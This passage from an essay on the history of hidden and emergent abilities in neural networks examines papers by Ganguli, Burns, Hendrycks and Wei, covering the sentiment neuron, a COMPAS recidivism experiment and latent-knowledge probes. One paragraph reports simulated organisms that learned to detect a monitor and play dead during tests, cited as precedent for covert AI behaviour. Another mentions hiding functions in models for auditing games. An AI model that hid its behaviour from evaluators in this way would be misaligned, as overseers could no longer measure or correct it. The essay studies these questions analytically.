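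A reference list can also suggest a connection that isn't there. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), whose subtitle refers to eliciting strong capabilities, cites the 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues that contains the wolf and husky example, a famous case of a classifier using a shortcut. People may cite that paper for its main contribution, a way of explaining any classifier's predictions, so the citation alone doesn't show that this elicitation research drew on the shortcut.

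### A biased program and an unforeseen ability

Of the four papers, the one by Ganguli and colleagues comes closest to using an early case to make a point about unknown abilities, in its COMPAS experiment. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was inaccurate and racially biased. Two years later, other researchers found that people with little or no experience of criminal justice made similar errors when given short descriptions of the same defendants. Ganguli and colleagues showed language models of various sizes 50 examples with the correct answers, then gave them these descriptions and asked whether each person would commit another crime within two years.

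Accuracy rose with size, and the largest model, with 52 billion weights, reached 63%, against 66% for COMPAS. To measure bias, the researchers looked at people who did not reoffend and calculated

ratio = share of Black defendants wrongly flagged / share of white defendants wrongly flagged

A fair program would score 1 on this measure. COMPAS scored 1.92. The largest model scored 1.5 when the description left out race and 2.21 when it included race.

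Ganguli and colleagues think no one should use language models for this purpose. They chose the task because it is plainly objectionable, and they stress that the model had acquired the ability to do it as well as the bias. They think large models probably have many other undiscovered skills that are harmful in themselves or that the models use in a biased way. This passage meets the full test for an unforeseen-contents warning. It also discusses together the two subjects that *Concrete Problems* had treated separately.

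Ganguli and colleagues' 2022 warning rests on their new experiment, for which the ProPublica investigation supplied the data and a standard of comparison. That investigation found that a program built to predict reoffending did so unfairly, but it didn't discover an unplanned ability. Ganguli and colleagues also suspect that their model's bias came partly from the 50 examples, so the experiment doesn't isolate the bias that came from training. The classifier that OpenAI fitted to its review-reading network in 2017 raised the same difficulty.

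### Reviews and hidden knowledge

Burns and colleagues came much closer to repeating the 2017 discovery. They wanted to find out, without using labels, what a model represents as true even when it gives a false answer.

1. Write out a yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer. Call the two versions x⁺ and x⁻. One of them must be true and the other false.
2. Run both through the model and record its internal values. Then subtract the average for all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and do the same for "no", so that the words themselves matter less.
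3. Fit a probe p that turns these values into a probability of being true, by minimising

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + (min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)})²

The first part penalises a probe whose two probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this by always outputting one half, so the second part rewards it for giving one version a probability near zero.

On ten sets of questions, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe fitted with labels reached 83.7%, so the method missed a good deal. In a simpler version, the researchers took the difference between the two sets of internal values for each question and found the direction in which these differences varied most. They compare this version, which scored 70.1%, with the work of Bolukbasi and colleagues, who had found a direction for gender in word embeddings. Burns and colleagues call the methods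 similar in spirit, which does not amount to crediting the older paper with giving them the idea.

Two of the ten sets consisted of film reviews from IMDB and product reviews from Amazon, to be classed as favourable or unfavourable. In one test the researchers used DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words. They could class Amazon reviews correctly 93.7% of the time from the model's internal values, but only 71.6% of the time from its outputs. They had designed the test to make the outputs uninformative, so the gap is larger than an ordinary user would see. Still, a model trained on unlabelled text had again learned to judge reviews, and researchers had to examine its internal values to find out how well.

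Burns and colleagues relate their aim to the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. They say the report approaches the problem through worst-case theory, while they try to make progress on it with current models. By their account, then, their work belongs to a line of research that starts with Paul Christiano's thought experiments. Their paper does not connect the work with the sentiment neuron.

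### A problem presented as new

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the early cases and also deny that early networks generally had the problem. They write that it was "often trivial" to know the limits of early models, since a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, can do little except classify digits. They contrast this with recent models, whose designers do not always realise at first what the models can do. In one of their examples, the makers of a model that links images with text had already released it when users discovered that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request greatly improved the pictures people made with it.

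*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* also lists emergent abilities among the problems that had arisen since *Concrete Problems*. Steinhardt and John Schulman co-wrote both agendas, so the list is good evidence of how people who had worked on safety throughout the period saw these abilities.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), from the Center for Research on Foundation Models, attributes new emergent abilities to scale and warns that nobody clearly understands what such models can do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) names the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem", in which a model reaches users with dangerous abilities that its developer failed to predict or detect. The paper gives this as one reason why regulating the most advanced models differs fundamentally from regulating other software and most other AI. A developer who doesn't know what a model can do can't know everything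 to guard against, so the paper argues that regulation should cover development as well as release.

Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly cite one early case as a precedent. A 2018 collection of anecdotes about artificial evolution describes simulated organisms that evolved to detect when a monitor was examining them. They played dead during the examination and behaved differently afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues write that covert behaviour in future AI would therefore be "not unprecedented". The case matters for elicitation because a test of such an organism would measure less activity than it showed outside the test. But the organisms were products of simulated evolution, not trained neural networks, and Hendrycks and colleagues made the comparison three years after the collection appeared.

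Wei and colleagues also name precursors in a footnote. They suggest that emergent abilities in language processing could go back to a 2004 paper on using word clusters to tag names, a 2005 thesis on learning from partly labelled text, or earlier. These precursors come from work on learning from text and don't include the sentiment neuron or safety research.

### Are hidden and emergent abilities the same?

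Whether the sentiment neuron counts as an early example depends on which later problem is meant. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. This definition is narrower than the older idea of a feature that nobody planned. The 2017 result does not show that the sentiment neuron meets it, because a smaller network might also have learned sentiment, though less well.

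Some of the jumps that Wei and colleagues describe may also depend on the scoring method. Suppose an answer has five characters and counts as correct only if all five are right. If a model gets each character right with probability p, independently, its expected score is p⁵. As p rises from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.2% to 8% to 59%, so steady progress looks like a sudden leap. Wei and colleagues checked six tasks and found that models were assigning better probabilities to the correct answers even while their scores were flat. They do not consider this conclusive, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks and they could not predict from the probabilities where a jump would come.

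The neuron is a better example of the broader problem in *Predictability and Surprise*. Ganguli and colleagues point out that any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so a particular ability can change quickly while the model's overall error falls smoothly. They add that some abilities may stay unknown until someone supplies the right input. Likewise, nobody could tell from the training score of OpenAI's network that it could recognise a complaint. By this definition the neuron is an earlier but mild instance, since OpenAI was already looking for sentiment and the ability was harmless. The pneumonia shortcut fits neither this definition nor the narrower one, because it was a weakness and not an ability.

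### Influence without citation

The sentiment neuron was arguably an indirect cause of elicitation research, because its discovery encouraged OpenAI to build the kind of system that later made people worry about hidden abilities. OpenAI credited the neuron when it introduced its first GPT model in 2018. GPT-2 and GPT-3 followed, and the papers of 2021 and 2022 largely discussed these models' unexpected abilities. How much difference the discovery made is uncertain, since OpenAI might have trained similar models anyway.

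There is no comparable evidence that it influenced how safety researchers thought. The question is hard to settle because ideas can pass between people without a citation. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that researchers test detection methods by hiding functions in a model, with some researchers acting as attackers and others as auditors. This closely resembles the auditing game that Chris Olah's team played at OpenAI. Evan Hubinger had described that game in 2019, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not cite his description. Two of those colleagues, Schulman and Steinhardt, had written *Concrete Problems* with Olah and may have heard of the game from him. The idea is also obvious enough that they could have come up with it independently.

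### Choosing cases in hindsight

A history of precursors is hard to test because the historian can pick out the findings that resemble later problems. Suppose researchers published 300 unexpected findings about trained systems in a decade, and each had a 5% chance of resembling some later problem by accident. A historian who knew the later problem would have about 15 striking anticipations to describe. The history would leave out the other 285 findings, so readers could not tell that chance alone would produce about 15 matches. A fair test would start with a list of findings compiled by someone who didn't know what came next.

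The choice of examples can also make a problem look newer than it is. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate early models with a digit classifier, an especially unsurprising network. The contrast between early and recent models would look much weaker if they had used the sentiment neuron instead. They write "often", which leaves room for exceptions, and they may well be right about most networks of the time, but a single example of either kind can't show what was typical.

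Later writers cite Tay for different dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it for the danger of poisoned data, and Ganguli and colleagues for that of releasing a system without proper scrutiny. Ganguli and colleagues took their account from a 2017 article, *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, which claimed within about a year of the event that the failure was foreseeable. That may be true, but the article appeared after the failure, so it was not a warning.

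*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a collection of tests from 2022 as a key early investigation. Its authors chose papers by searching Google Scholar for "Emergent Abilities" together with "Large Language model". This search favours work published after those phrases became common, and would probably miss the 2017 paper about generating reviews that reported the sentiment neuron. However, the survey also covers structures that form inside models, including neurons that do not depend on any particular language, which resemble the sentiment neuron more than a jump in a test score does.

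GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than guessing on a test of what words mean in context when given only one example. Brown and colleagues suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed building a model of comparable size that could read in both directions. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later beat guessing on the same test without that change. In hindsight, GPT-3's failure can look like a sign of an ability still to come, but in 2020 it was equally good evidence of a limit.

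### A precursor that nobody recognised

Someone could object that citations and contemporary comments are the wrong evidence for deciding what counts as an early case. A doctor may record a patient's symptoms without realising that the disease is new. If later doctors identify the disease from those notes, the patient was an early case, whatever the first doctor thought. By the same reasoning, the lack of comment from safety writers in 2017 does not affect whether OpenAI's network had an ability that its training score concealed.

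This objection is correct about earlier instances. It also explains why the reference lists matter less than they first appear to, because they are evidence of what later researchers read and found useful, but little evidence of what the old networks contained. A historian who accepted only recognised precursors would have to say that a problem begins when somebody names it, which is false of diseases and no more plausible for software.

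Doctors can diagnose an old case because their definition of the disease does not depend on that patient, but hidden abilities have no agreed definition of that kind. If a hidden ability is any ability that the training score does not reveal, the sentiment neuron qualifies, and so perhaps do the units that Karpathy and colleagues found in 2015, which tracked quotation marks and the position in a line. If the ability must also surprise the people who tested for it, GPT-2's French is a better candidate. If it must be dangerous, as in *Frontier AI Regulation*, none of the features that researchers found before 2020 and described as useful is a clear case. Anyone who claims a precursor has to choose a definition first and keep to it even when it excludes a favourite example.
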